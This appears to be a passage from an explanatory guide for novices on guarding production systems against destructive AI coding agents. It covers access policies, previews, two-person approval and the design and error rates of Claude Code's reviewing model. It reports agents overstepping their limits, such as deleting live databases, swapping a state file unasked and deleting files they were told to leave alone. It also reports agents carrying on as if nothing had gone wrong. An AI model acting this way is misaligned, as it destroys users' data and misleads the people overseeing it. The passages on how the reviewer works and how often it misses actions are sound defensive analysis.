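The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but told the Financial Times that this was a coincidence, and the newspaper's sources described tools with an engineer's full permissions. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion of the environment, whether Kiro chose to delete it or an engineer typed the command by hand.

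Amazon is therefore right that this could happen with any tool, but a broad role may be more dangerous with some tools than with others. An agent may try to fix a fault by deleting a whole environment, which an engineer who has held wide permissions for years may never consider. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published figures that would let anyone else check.

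Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but a prompt would have stopped the deletion only if the engineer had refused permission.

### Permissions by environment and type of action

Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design combines approval with permissions. It sorts an agent's actions by what they do and where they happen:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
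|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read logs and settings) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft or preview a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Someone receives a notification | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete something) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

For a novice, the most important entry is the refusal in the bottom right. Under this scheme, the shop's agent could not empty `pg_wal` even if the operator approved. The entry above it is weaker because it depends on the operator's judgement.

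Kubernetes itself would enforce the refusal, so it would hold even if an agent bypassed the other controls with a stolen token. The design also checks the details of a request. An agent with permission to change how many copies of a program are running could stop the program by setting the number to zero. An ordinary Kubernetes role cannot allow other changes to the number while forbidding zero, so the design adds a rule that rejects zero.

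Nobody has run a trial of this design. Podala Narasimha works through four imagined attacks and failures but reports no measurements of how often the controls would work or how much they would slow people down. The table is a sensible starting point for a policy, but it provides no evidence that such a policy reduces accidents.

### Getting the settings right

If a role at Amazon could have broader permissions than expected, a novice's first policy will probably have gaps too. The shop's policy has a large gap because its rules apply only inside the database server. Anyone who logs in to the shop's cloud account as its owner can still delete the whole server from the provider's web page. The freelancer would also have to create a restricted cloud login for daily use and keep the owner's password away from the agent.

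Few novices would suspect that permission to view information can give someone full control of a server. On some older Linux systems, for example, `sudo systemctl status` only displays information, but it opens its output in a viewer from which the user can start a new command line with administrator rights.

Podala Narasimha's sample rules, which the paper describes as illustrative, are also easy to copy wrongly. One sample blocks deletions only when the request comes from an account in the agents' group. In the recommended layout, agents send their requests through separate tool programs with accounts in a different group, so this rule alone would not block their deletions. The paper specifies elsewhere that the rules should cover both groups. Another sample refuses restarts outside production, although the table makes them automatic in development. As Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, an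 unwanted refusal is easier to notice than a missing one. A user would notice the refused restart within a day, but might not discover the gap in the deletion rule until something had been deleted.

A novice could ask the AI tool to write the policy, and a current model may well do it better than they could. The novice can then test the policy without understanding every line. For example, they can ask an administrator to create an empty database called `scrap`, then log in with the agent's account themselves and try to delete it. If the deletion succeeds, the policy is wrong, but the shop has lost no data. A refusal is encouraging, but only for that login and that action, so this test wouldn't reveal the hole in the cloud account.

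A novice can avoid much of this work by using a platform that sets the permissions, as Replit now does for the databases it manages. When choosing a tool, a novice could reasonably care more about what it prevents the agent from doing by default than about how many settings it offers. An app may still use another company's database through a credential that the user added, and Replit's protection may not cover that database. Replit's guide explains how to check whether an app uses one.

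### When the policy gets in the way

People who run into a refusal tend to look for a way past it. Madden admits that giving an agent production credentials is bad practice but writes that "lots of us do it anyway", especially on small projects, because it is convenient. Nobody seems to have measured how often restricted operators end up with full access. The shop's operator, for example, might hit three refusals on a Saturday afternoon and ask the freelancer, who is at a wedding, for an administrator's password. If the freelancer sends it and nobody remembers to change it after the shop is open again, the operator keeps full access.

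A policy that refuses too much can therefore leave a shop less safe than a slightly looser one that people keep. It helps to use each refusal to learn what access the task needs. If the operator needs to clear old system logs, the freelancer should grant permission for that action alone, because general administrator rights would also allow many actions the operator doesn't need.

Emergencies need separate access rules. NIST's catalogue allows for emergency accounts that skip the normal approval process, provided that the system later disables them automatically. The shop could keep an emergency password on paper, where no agent can read it, and the freelancer could change it after each use. But a novice with that password and a confident AI tool would again be free to empty `pg_wal`. The shop might therefore let the operator use the password only with the freelancer on the phone.

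That rule could keep the bicycle parts shop closed for the rest of the day, but losing an afternoon's sales is probably better than risking the orders database. A hospital that can't open its patient records may have to accept more risk, and it should pay for someone who can always answer the phone.

### Harm from permissions the task needs

Even a perfect policy must allow the actions that the work requires, and as Podala Narasimha puts it, a policy "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise". The shop's operator is allowed to restart the database at noon, with forty customers at the checkout, as well as at four in the morning.

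Limiting the number of changes an agent can make can reduce this kind of harm. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a program when the real problem is a failing database. The design sets such a limit and passes the problem to a person after repeated failures. The shop could similarly allow only three restarts an hour, which would stop the loop but wouldn't prevent a single badly timed restart.

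Limits work less well when one command can affect a lot of data. The website needs permission to change prices, so an agent working with the website's login could set every price to zero in one step. The freelancer could forbid a price of zero, but the agent could still set other wrong prices.

Someone also has to be able to delete databases the shop no longer needs. Under the policy, that person is the freelancer, who may use an agent too. The server will accept a deletion from the freelancer's account even if it is a mistake.

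## Recognising a destructive command and showing its effects

Somebody always needs permission to delete things, so an access policy cannot block every dangerous command. Whoever holds that permission has to recognise such a command before it runs and see what it would change.

### Reversibility and reach

To recognise a destructive command, an operator has to ask how they would undo it and how much it would affect. The command's name is a poor guide to either. Suppose the shop's agent proposes three commands one afternoon:

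| Command | How to undo it | What it affects | Destructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /tmp/photo-test` deletes a scratch folder of resized test photos | Make the photos again, in about a minute | Nothing that anyone uses | No |
| `cp sample.conf postgresql.conf` overwrites the database's settings with a sample file | Easy with a copy of the old file, slow guesswork without one | The whole shop | Yes, unless a copy exists |
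| A firewall change opens the database server to every address on the internet | Close it again in seconds, though nobody can recall data that a stranger has copied | Every customer on file | Yes |

A filter that blocks `rm` would stop the harmless command and let the other two through. Filters on command text also miss equivalent commands.

The overwritten settings file gets harder to fix with time. PostgreSQL reads the file when it starts or when somebody tells it to reload, so the shop would keep selling until the next restart, perhaps weeks later. Until then, an operator who notices the mistake can rebuild the file from the old settings, which the running database can still list. After the restart, those settings are gone, and perhaps nobody will remember the `cp`.

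Opening the firewall deletes nothing, and the database still requires a password. But if that password is weak, an attacker could read customers' data while the firewall is open, and closing it an hour later would not undo that.

A scratch folder is safe to delete only while it holds nothing important. If the operator saves the only copy of a supplier's price list there, deleting the folder with `rm` becomes destructive. The operator therefore has to judge a command by the state of the system when it runs, and that state can change without their noticing.

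### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live system behind its course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev gives a timeline of the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds some details.

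The platform ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, which he also teaches. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a record of the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. What the command deletes therefore depends on which state file is in the folder, and that changed twice in one evening.

| State file in the folder | Effect of Terraform's next command |
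|---|---|
| None, because it was on another computer | `terraform apply` builds everything a second time |
| A new one, listing the accidental duplicates | `terraform destroy` removes the duplicates |
| The old one, listing the live platform | `terraform destroy` removes the live platform |

Grigorev wanted to host a second website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, although his agent, Claude Code, advised keeping them separate. A separate project would have prevented the errors that followed, because it would have had no existing resources to duplicate.

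At about 10 p.m. he began deploying the site from a new computer. He thought the state file was in shared online storage, but it was still on his old computer. With no record of the existing platform, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. He noticed the number, but the agent had permission checks off and was already carrying out the plan. A compulsory pause between the plan and the changes would have stopped the process here, since he could tell from the number alone that something was wrong. He cancelled the deployment partway through, which left some duplicate resources.

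He then asked the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he recalls telling it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Neither account describes him approving a list, and with permission checks off, the agent did not have to wait for his approval. A check that blocked every deletion until he had approved the resources by name would have enforced his instruction and would also have applied to the later command that did the damage.

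While the agent worked, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, and he did not notice. A prompt before any change to the state file could have prevented the replacement. He says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy` if he had been working by hand.

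The agent next proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this "looked logical", and it would have been with the previous state file. He let the command run. A preview would have listed the live database, the private network and the load balancers, and he knew the platform well enough to recognise them. Deletion protection would have saved the database even if he had not read the list.

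He discovered the deletion when the website stopped loading. The automatic snapshots he had counted on had disappeared with the database. He paid for faster support, and AWS staff found a copy he could not see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and the table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows. The recovery was largely luck, because he had not known this copy existed.

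Grigorev is not a novice with Terraform, but he could not predict what this command would do because the agent had changed a file that his prediction depended on. Because he had delegated the steps, he no longer had an accurate understanding of the system, and for that one command he was in much the same position as a novice.

### Previews that match what runs

Some tools have a built-in dry run. `terraform plan` previews Terraform's changes, and `rsync`, a program that copies files between machines, has a `--dry-run` option. Plain `rm` has no equivalent. The operator has to list the files with another command first, and the list may not match what `rm` deletes if somebody adds a file in the meantime or the operator mistypes the folder.

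Terraform's preview is a kind of diff that marks each affected resource with a symbol: `+` for create, `~` for change, `-` for destroy, and `-/+` for destroy and replace. A novice can easily overlook one `-/+` among forty harmless changes. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform destroys and re-creates a resource when the cloud provider offers no way to make the requested change in place. Replacing a web server this way usually does little harm, but a replacement database starts out empty unless somebody restores the data, so the shop could lose all its orders.

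A preview protects the operator only if the command that runs afterwards does what the preview showed. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform normally makes a fresh plan, shows it and prompts for approval, while the `-auto-approve` option skips the prompt. The operator can also save a plan to a file, inspect it and then apply that file, and Terraform will perform only the operations in it. HashiCorp's *modes and options* adds that the company's hosted service discards a saved plan if the state changes before somebody confirms the plan. If Grigorev had used that service and prepared a plan to remove the duplicates, replacing the state file would have cancelled the plan.

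Terraform treats supplying a saved plan file as approval and applies the plan without prompting for confirmation, so an agent with the right credential can write a plan and apply it without anyone reading it. The credential that applies plans to production should therefore belong to a person, or to a separate program that waits for a person's approval.

In the Kubernetes design by Podala Narasimha, the approver sees the exact command and a dry-run diff. The system then computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the tool and its arguments. The approval expires and is valid only for a request with that fingerprint, so an agent cannot reuse approval for restarting one program to restart another. But a fingerprint of the command alone would not have helped Grigorev, because `terraform destroy` was the same command before and after the state file changed. The approval also needs to cover the list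 of affected resources.

Many web consoles make the user type a resource's name before deleting it. This helps when the operator has selected the wrong resource. Someone who believes they are cleaning up staging may stop when they have to type `orders-production`. It would not have helped the shop's operator, who knew the folder was called `pg_wal` but did not know what was in it. An agent can also type a name, so the confirmation box has to appear somewhere only the person can reach.

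### Refusals and delays

After the loss, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform. Terraform's version, `prevent_destroy`, is a line in the file that describes the database. HashiCorp warns that if somebody removes the database's whole entry from the file, the protection goes with it, and Terraform destroys the database the next time it applies the file. An agent asked to tidy up unused entries could remove that entry. The AWS setting is on the database itself, so editing the file does not remove it.

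Grigorev points out that anyone with enough access can still turn these protections off from the command line. Even so, the extra step gives a novice a warning they can understand. An operator who has never heard of a write-ahead log can see that a request to switch off deletion protection is a bad sign when they only asked for some disk space. Deletion protection stops someone from deleting the database server, but not from emptying the tables inside it.

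In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had lost files asked for the agent to preview large deletions and to move deleted files to the Recycle Bin by default. This kind of soft deletion also helps people who never read the preview, because they can restore the files afterwards.

The recovery period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. Soft-deleted files also continue to take up space. If the shop's operator had moved the contents of `pg_wal` to a recycle bin on the same disk, the disk would have stayed full, and the obvious next step would have been to empty the bin.

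An operator can create a delay without any special feature by switching something off before deleting it. Suppose the shop has an old server that nobody recognises. The operator can stop it for a month and see who complains, a practice that administrators call a scream test. It suits novices because they can learn from the complaints who depends on the server, and can undo the mistake by starting it again. The test has to last long enough to cover the server's normal use. If the shop's accountant uses it only once a year to prepare the tax return, nobody will complain until after it has been deleted.

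### What 290 reports have in common

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files. They presented the study at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Most (205) came from issues users filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

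They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. Of the total, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone. Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to three sources, which often overlapped:

| Source of the problem | Reports | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | It took an action that did not match the user's intent (130) |
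| The software that runs the model's commands | 218 | Its guardrails failed (147) |
| The user's review | 105 | The user had set the agent to approve everything automatically (80) |

In 31 of the 105 reports involving user review, the approval prompt did not tell the person enough to decide. It might show a long line of code, or a short command such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever is in that file. A better preview could have helped these people directly. It could help the larger group, who had turned the prompts off, only if it made prompts rare and useful enough for them to leave on. (People often approve without reading even when the prompts are on.)

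Where the researchers could tell what the agent had done, 44% of cases involved overwriting, 39% deleting and 17% leaking secrets. A safeguard that detects only deletions would therefore miss more than half of these cases. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so its answer when an operator asks whether everything went well is weak evidence that it did.

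Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. The 40% probably overstates how often agent errors are permanent, because people rarely file a public report about a file they restored in a minute. Most of the reports also concern programmers' own computers, where backups may be worse than on a company's servers. The study is therefore more useful for learning how things go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

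### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues attribute much of this to asking people to judge commands rather than their effects. Their remedy, YoloFS, is a *filesystem*, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. The agent works as usual and sees its own changes, but YoloFS keeps them in a separate area and leaves the real files untouched. At the end, the user reviews a list of files added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself, or discards them.

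YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If the agent sees something unexpected, it can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. Restoring a snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files and asks the user first.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a command that should have checked code for errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in 10 of the projects and asked the user first in the other. OpenAI's Codex asked the user in all 11, but its prompt showed only the command, not the hidden effects, so a user could easily have said yes. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11.

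The agent accepted the damage in the remaining three cases. In one, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. In the other two, a command overwrote configuration files, and the agent judged the new contents to be as expected. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but the researchers did not test whether real users would. A novice is least likely to catch these cases because the changes look like part of the job.

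Holding changes back did not hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed user involvement an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot, but in a large project users might miss an unwanted deletion among hundreds of legitimate changes.

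YoloFS covers only files on one machine, so it could not have held back `terraform destroy`, which sends its instructions to Amazon over the network. At the shop, YoloFS could have held back an agent's deletion of the contents of `pg_wal`. This would have protected the real log but left the disk full. The shop could have reopened only after the operator committed the deletion or found another fix, and the review would have shown the operator a long list of files they did not understand.

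### When the target is not what it seems

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

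The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock option prices. The agent's last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy where it could try out repairs. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which retells a later TechRadar report, adds that the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone. According to Antipov, an existing script could not update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy.

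The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script followed them and deleted what it found there. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records versions of a project, kept the project's history. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that this history was unrecoverable.

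This is a hard case for a preview to catch. Deleting the old mirror was a legitimate goal, and every path on a simple list would have begun with the mirror's own folder, so an experienced developer could have read the whole list and approved it. A dry run of the same script would also have listed the live files as part of the mirror. A file count would have helped only if it came from another source, because the script might also have reported 55,550 files for the mirror.

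A useful preview would have followed each link and grouped the files by their actual location, showing 7,332 in the mirror and 48,218 in the live project. Even a novice could then have seen the problem. A filesystem like YoloFS is well suited to producing such a list because it detects each change where it happens, but YoloFS runs only on Linux. Claude Code's own sandbox was no help either because, as Antipov notes, it does not work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

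Similar mix-ups have happened without junctions. One agent in the study by Zhong and colleagues tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's home directory, because `~` is command-line shorthand for that directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a clash between variables, the names a script uses for the things it works on. The personal website that lost its data to Prisma had the same problem with a database address.

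The operator needs to see the real target of a deletion, after the computer has followed every link and filled in every name. If the tool cannot show this, it is safer to run the deletion from an account without permission to change the live files.

### What a novice can read in a preview

A novice at the shop cannot tell whether a database needs `pg_wal`, but they can read a number, a date, a size, or the word "production", and they know what the business must not lose. Grigorev expected five or six planned resources and saw a hundred. Noticing the mismatch required no knowledge of Terraform, only a prior expectation. A novice can form one by writing down roughly how many things should change, and which ones, before looking at the preview.

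The preview should describe consequences in terms of the business. The examples below are invented:

| Technical preview | The same change as a consequence |
|---|---|
| `rm` on everything in `pg_wal` | Permanently deletes 3,840 files (60 GB) belonging to the order database. The newest dates from 9:14 this morning. The last backup of the orders is from Friday night. |
| `-/+` beside the orders database | Deletes the order database and creates an empty one. All orders disappear from the website until someone restores a backup. |
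| Allow port 5432 from `0.0.0.0/0` | Lets anyone on the internet try to log in to the customer database. At present only the website can. |

The top row doesn't explain write-ahead logging, and the operator may still not know why the files matter. But "9:14 this morning" contradicts the AI tool's description of the files as old logs, and anyone who runs a shop can understand what it would mean to go back to Friday's orders.

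Who writes the preview matters as much as how clear it is. If the AI tool that proposed the command also writes the preview, it may give a clear but wrong description, such as "Removes old database logs to free 60 GB". The server can supply the number of files, their size, their dates and the account that owns them without relying on the model's understanding, and the backup system can supply the time of the last backup. An explanation from the model may still be useful, but the preview should show it separately from this data so that the operator can notice when the two disagree.

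A preview should list permanent deletions and exposures first, then changes that are hard to reverse, and give only a count of the rest, because a long list can hide the one line that matters. It should not put a red warning on every change, because an operator who sees the same warning for a scratch folder and the orders database can't tell from it which change is more serious.

Plain wording will not stop every bad approval. Participants in Yan's experiment read requests in everyday language and still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Describing a command's consequences is still worthwhile because it gives a novice a fair chance of noticing a problem, but configuring a resource to block deletion protects operators who miss it.

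When an agent gives only a command and a reason for it, the operator can try to complete this sentence before approving: "If this is wrong, I will get the data back from ___, which will take ___ and lose ___." The operator needs to have checked each answer, because an assurance from the AI tool could be part of the same mistake. For the scratch folder of photos, filling in the blanks takes a few seconds. For `pg_wal`, the operator could at best restore Friday night's backup, which would take several hours and lose every order placed since. That is reason enough to leave the files alone and phone the freelancer.

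## Review by a colleague or by another model

Phoning the freelancer helps because the shop's operator is badly placed to review their own request. The operator believes `pg_wal` holds old logs, so when they reread the `rm` command, they check it against the same wrong belief. They asked for disk space and the command frees some, so it looks like what they wanted. They are also in a hurry, because the shop loses sales while the database is down.

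A good reviewer knows the system and has no stake in finishing quickly. The freelancer meets both conditions, since he or she knows what a write-ahead log is and gains nothing if the shop reopens ten minutes sooner. The operator's friend has no stake in finishing either, but she is a MySQL engineer and approved the deletion because she didn't know PostgreSQL well enough. A colleague who knows PostgreSQL well but shares the operator's deadline might approve it without reading it properly.

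The operator's wording also affects the review. If the operator asks, "Can you approve deleting some old database logs?", the reviewer inherits the operator's mistake about what the files are. If the operator instead writes, "The disk filled up, the database crashed, and I plan to run this command," the reviewer can identify the files independently.

A second person may not help. In Skitka's flight simulator, a second crew member, who also had other work to do, made no significant difference. Each person may assume that the other has checked.

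### Two-person approval at the shop

Under *two-person approval*, a change does not run until someone other than the requester has agreed to it. Suppose the shop requires this for anything that deletes data on the database server. On the Saturday of the crash, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Run `rm` on everything in `pg_wal` on the production database server |
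| Reason | Disk full, database stopped at about 9:15 |
| Preview | 3,840 files, 60 GB, newest from 9:14 this morning |
| How to undo it | Restore Friday night's backup and lose every order since |
| Reviewer | The freelancer, by name |
| Decision | Refused at 9:50. Delete last year's system logs instead |

The record names one reviewer because people who receive a request as a group can each leave it to the others. The approval covers only this command and this preview, so the operator has to ask again if either changes. If something goes wrong, the shop can see who approved the command and what they knew at the time.

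The server has to enforce the rule, or an operator in a hurry will skip the form. At the shop, only the freelancer's account can delete database files, so the freelancer runs any deletion they approve. A larger firm might use a separate program that holds the credential and makes the change once it receives a valid approval. That program should reject approvals from the requester and from any agent working under the requester's account.

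Software teams often review code through a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode by default stops the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. But it lets the agent push changes straight to the project's main branch, which can bypass review. A team that wants review therefore has to turn on branch protection at the service that hosts its code, where it applies no matter what the agent tries.

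The shop also needs an emergency route for when the freelancer doesn't answer. It could name a second person to call and list what the operator may do alone, such as putting up a "back soon" page or renting a larger disk. The larger disk costs a little more each month but deletes nothing, and here it would have let the shop reopen. If somebody has to make a risky change alone, the system should alert the freelancer, who should review it on the next working day. If people use the emergency route every week, the normal one is probably too slow.

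### Teams of one

A person who works alone cannot have two-person approval, even if they are given a second account to approve with. They can pay a freelancer by the hour to review a change, or ask their hosting company's support staff. Waiting until the next morning removes some of the pressure to finish, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack, such as what PostgreSQL's `pg_wal` directory is for.

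The easiest second opinion to get is from another AI model. The operator should start a new conversation, preferably with a different company's model, and ask about the facts without mentioning the first tool's conclusion. A leading question such as "Are these old logs safe to delete?" is likely to get a yes. It is better to ask "What does PostgreSQL keep in `pg_wal`, and what happens if I delete it after a crash?", which any current model would very likely answer correctly. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence if both relied on the same mistaken description from the operator.

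### Amazon's disputed approval rules

According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The press reported the plan in March 2026, after the Financial Times had seen an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell about the company's recent outages.

Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need this sign-off. In a public correction, which the newsletter Last Week in AWS dates to 11 March, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

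Business Insider then reported on internal documents that described a different rule. According to the broadcaster NDTV, the documents announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems had to record each change in an internal documentation and approval tool and get two people to review it. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, another summary of the report, adds that Amazon traced some failures to missing or bypassed two-person authorisation.

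These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon denied having a rule about AI-assisted changes by less experienced engineers, whereas the reported reset covered changes to critical systems regardless of who wrote them or what tools they used. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial. The sign-off rule in Treadwell's email remains unexplained. Amazon may have planned the rule and then dropped it, or the Financial Times may have read too much into the email.

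Amazon had already announced "mandatory peer review for production access" in February, as one of its new safeguards after the interruption to AWS Cost Explorer. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Reviewing access may also be weaker than reviewing changes, because a colleague could approve an engineer's access for the afternoon without seeing any of the commands.

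For a small firm, a review rule based on the system being changed is more practical than one based on AI use or job title. A server can detect an attempt to change the orders database, but not whether a chatbot suggested the command. The engineer who followed advice from the outdated wiki would have looked like any other engineer. Job titles are also a poor guide to who knows a particular system. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect business-critical matters such as revenue, but this still relies on people to report that they used AI.

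NDTV also reports that, according to Amazon's documents, a production change deployed without the formal approval process caused an outage on 5 March and 6.3 million lost orders. If so, Amazon already had a review process that might have caught the problem, but the change could reach production without it.

### How well people review AI-made changes

There is little direct evidence that colleagues catch the faults in AI-made changes. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others, which found that pull requests with an AI co-author received fewer comments and reviews than those written only by people, and were merged faster. This suggests lighter review, but the AI may have helped mostly with simpler changes, and a count of comments doesn't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

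Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study of developers reviewing code. The developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall. They also behaved differently from how they had said they would, so a team's promise to take extra care with AI-written changes is weak evidence that it will.

Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, but each was reviewing an agent that was working on the tester's own task. The result is therefore evidence against relying on the requester to catch dangerous commands, and shows much less about how well a colleague with no stake in the task would catch them.

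### What a reviewing model sees and blocks

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model is normally another version of Claude. Reading files and editing them in the working folder mostly skip this review, and the user's own rules settle some other actions. Most shell commands go to the reviewer before they run.

According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive command output or file contents, since these could include hostile instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

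Auto mode's default rules block many actions, including `terraform destroy`, production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. After a block, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can also write an "ask" rule for any command they want to decide on themselves.

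Suppose the shop's operator gives the agent full access and types "The disk is full, delete whatever we don't need." The agent tries to empty `pg_wal`. The reviewer should block the command. It cannot see the directory listing with this morning's dates, but it probably recognises the directory's name, and the rule against destroying existing files applies even if it doesn't.

The operator can then remove the block. Anthropic says a general permission, such as "you can force-push", is not enough, because the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "Yes, permanently delete everything in `pg_wal`" may well meet that standard. The reviewer can check whether the operator agreed to the deletion, but not whether they understood it.

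The freelancer could prevent this by adding a *hard deny* rule, which the reviewer enforces even if the user asks for the action. The operator could still switch out of auto mode or type the command themselves, so the rule does not replace the server's permissions.

### Published error rates

A reviewing model can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. In 2026, Anthropic published rates for both errors for a version of auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. In that version, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

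| Test | Mistake | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms at the cost of more misses.

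The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an operator, because those actions came from agents trying to help in real sessions. It is also the least precise, because it is based on about nine misses in a sample of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

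Even with a false-alarm rate this low, the share of blocks that are right depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose these rates apply to the imaginary operator who runs 1,000 AI-written commands a year. If 20 commands are dangerous, the reviewer blocks about 17 of them and about four harmless ones, so a block is usually right. If a better agent produces only one dangerous command a year, the reviewer still blocks about four harmless ones, so most blocks are wrong. A novice who has correctly overridden four blocks may well override the block on the dangerous command too.

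Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed. The test used deliberate attacks, however, and an operator's agent is more likely to make an honest mistake.

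Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, there was serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, about as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The sessions were real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

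Outside tests of auto mode matter because Anthropic sells the product. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous operations tasks. These tasks resemble a novice's vague requests more closely than plainly dangerous commands do.

### The argument for replacing the novice's approval

If a model reviews commands better than a novice can, perhaps the novice should stop approving them. The argument runs like this:

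1. An approval protects a system only if the reviewer refuses dangerous commands.
2. A capable model recognises more dangerous commands than a novice does.
3. A model's attention does not fade during a long session.
4. The model should therefore decide, and the novice's approval adds too little to be worth the interruption.

Anthropic's experiment supports the second and third premises. Auto mode reviewed the same dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 89% of them. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. The table shows how its decisions and the testers' overlapped. Some entries were calculated by subtraction.

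| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also approved or refused every command, they and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. So for clearly dangerous commands, a person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to a good reviewing model. Yan's participants did no better with a model's help than without it, but that model left them to decide on every unrequested action.

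#### Shared errors

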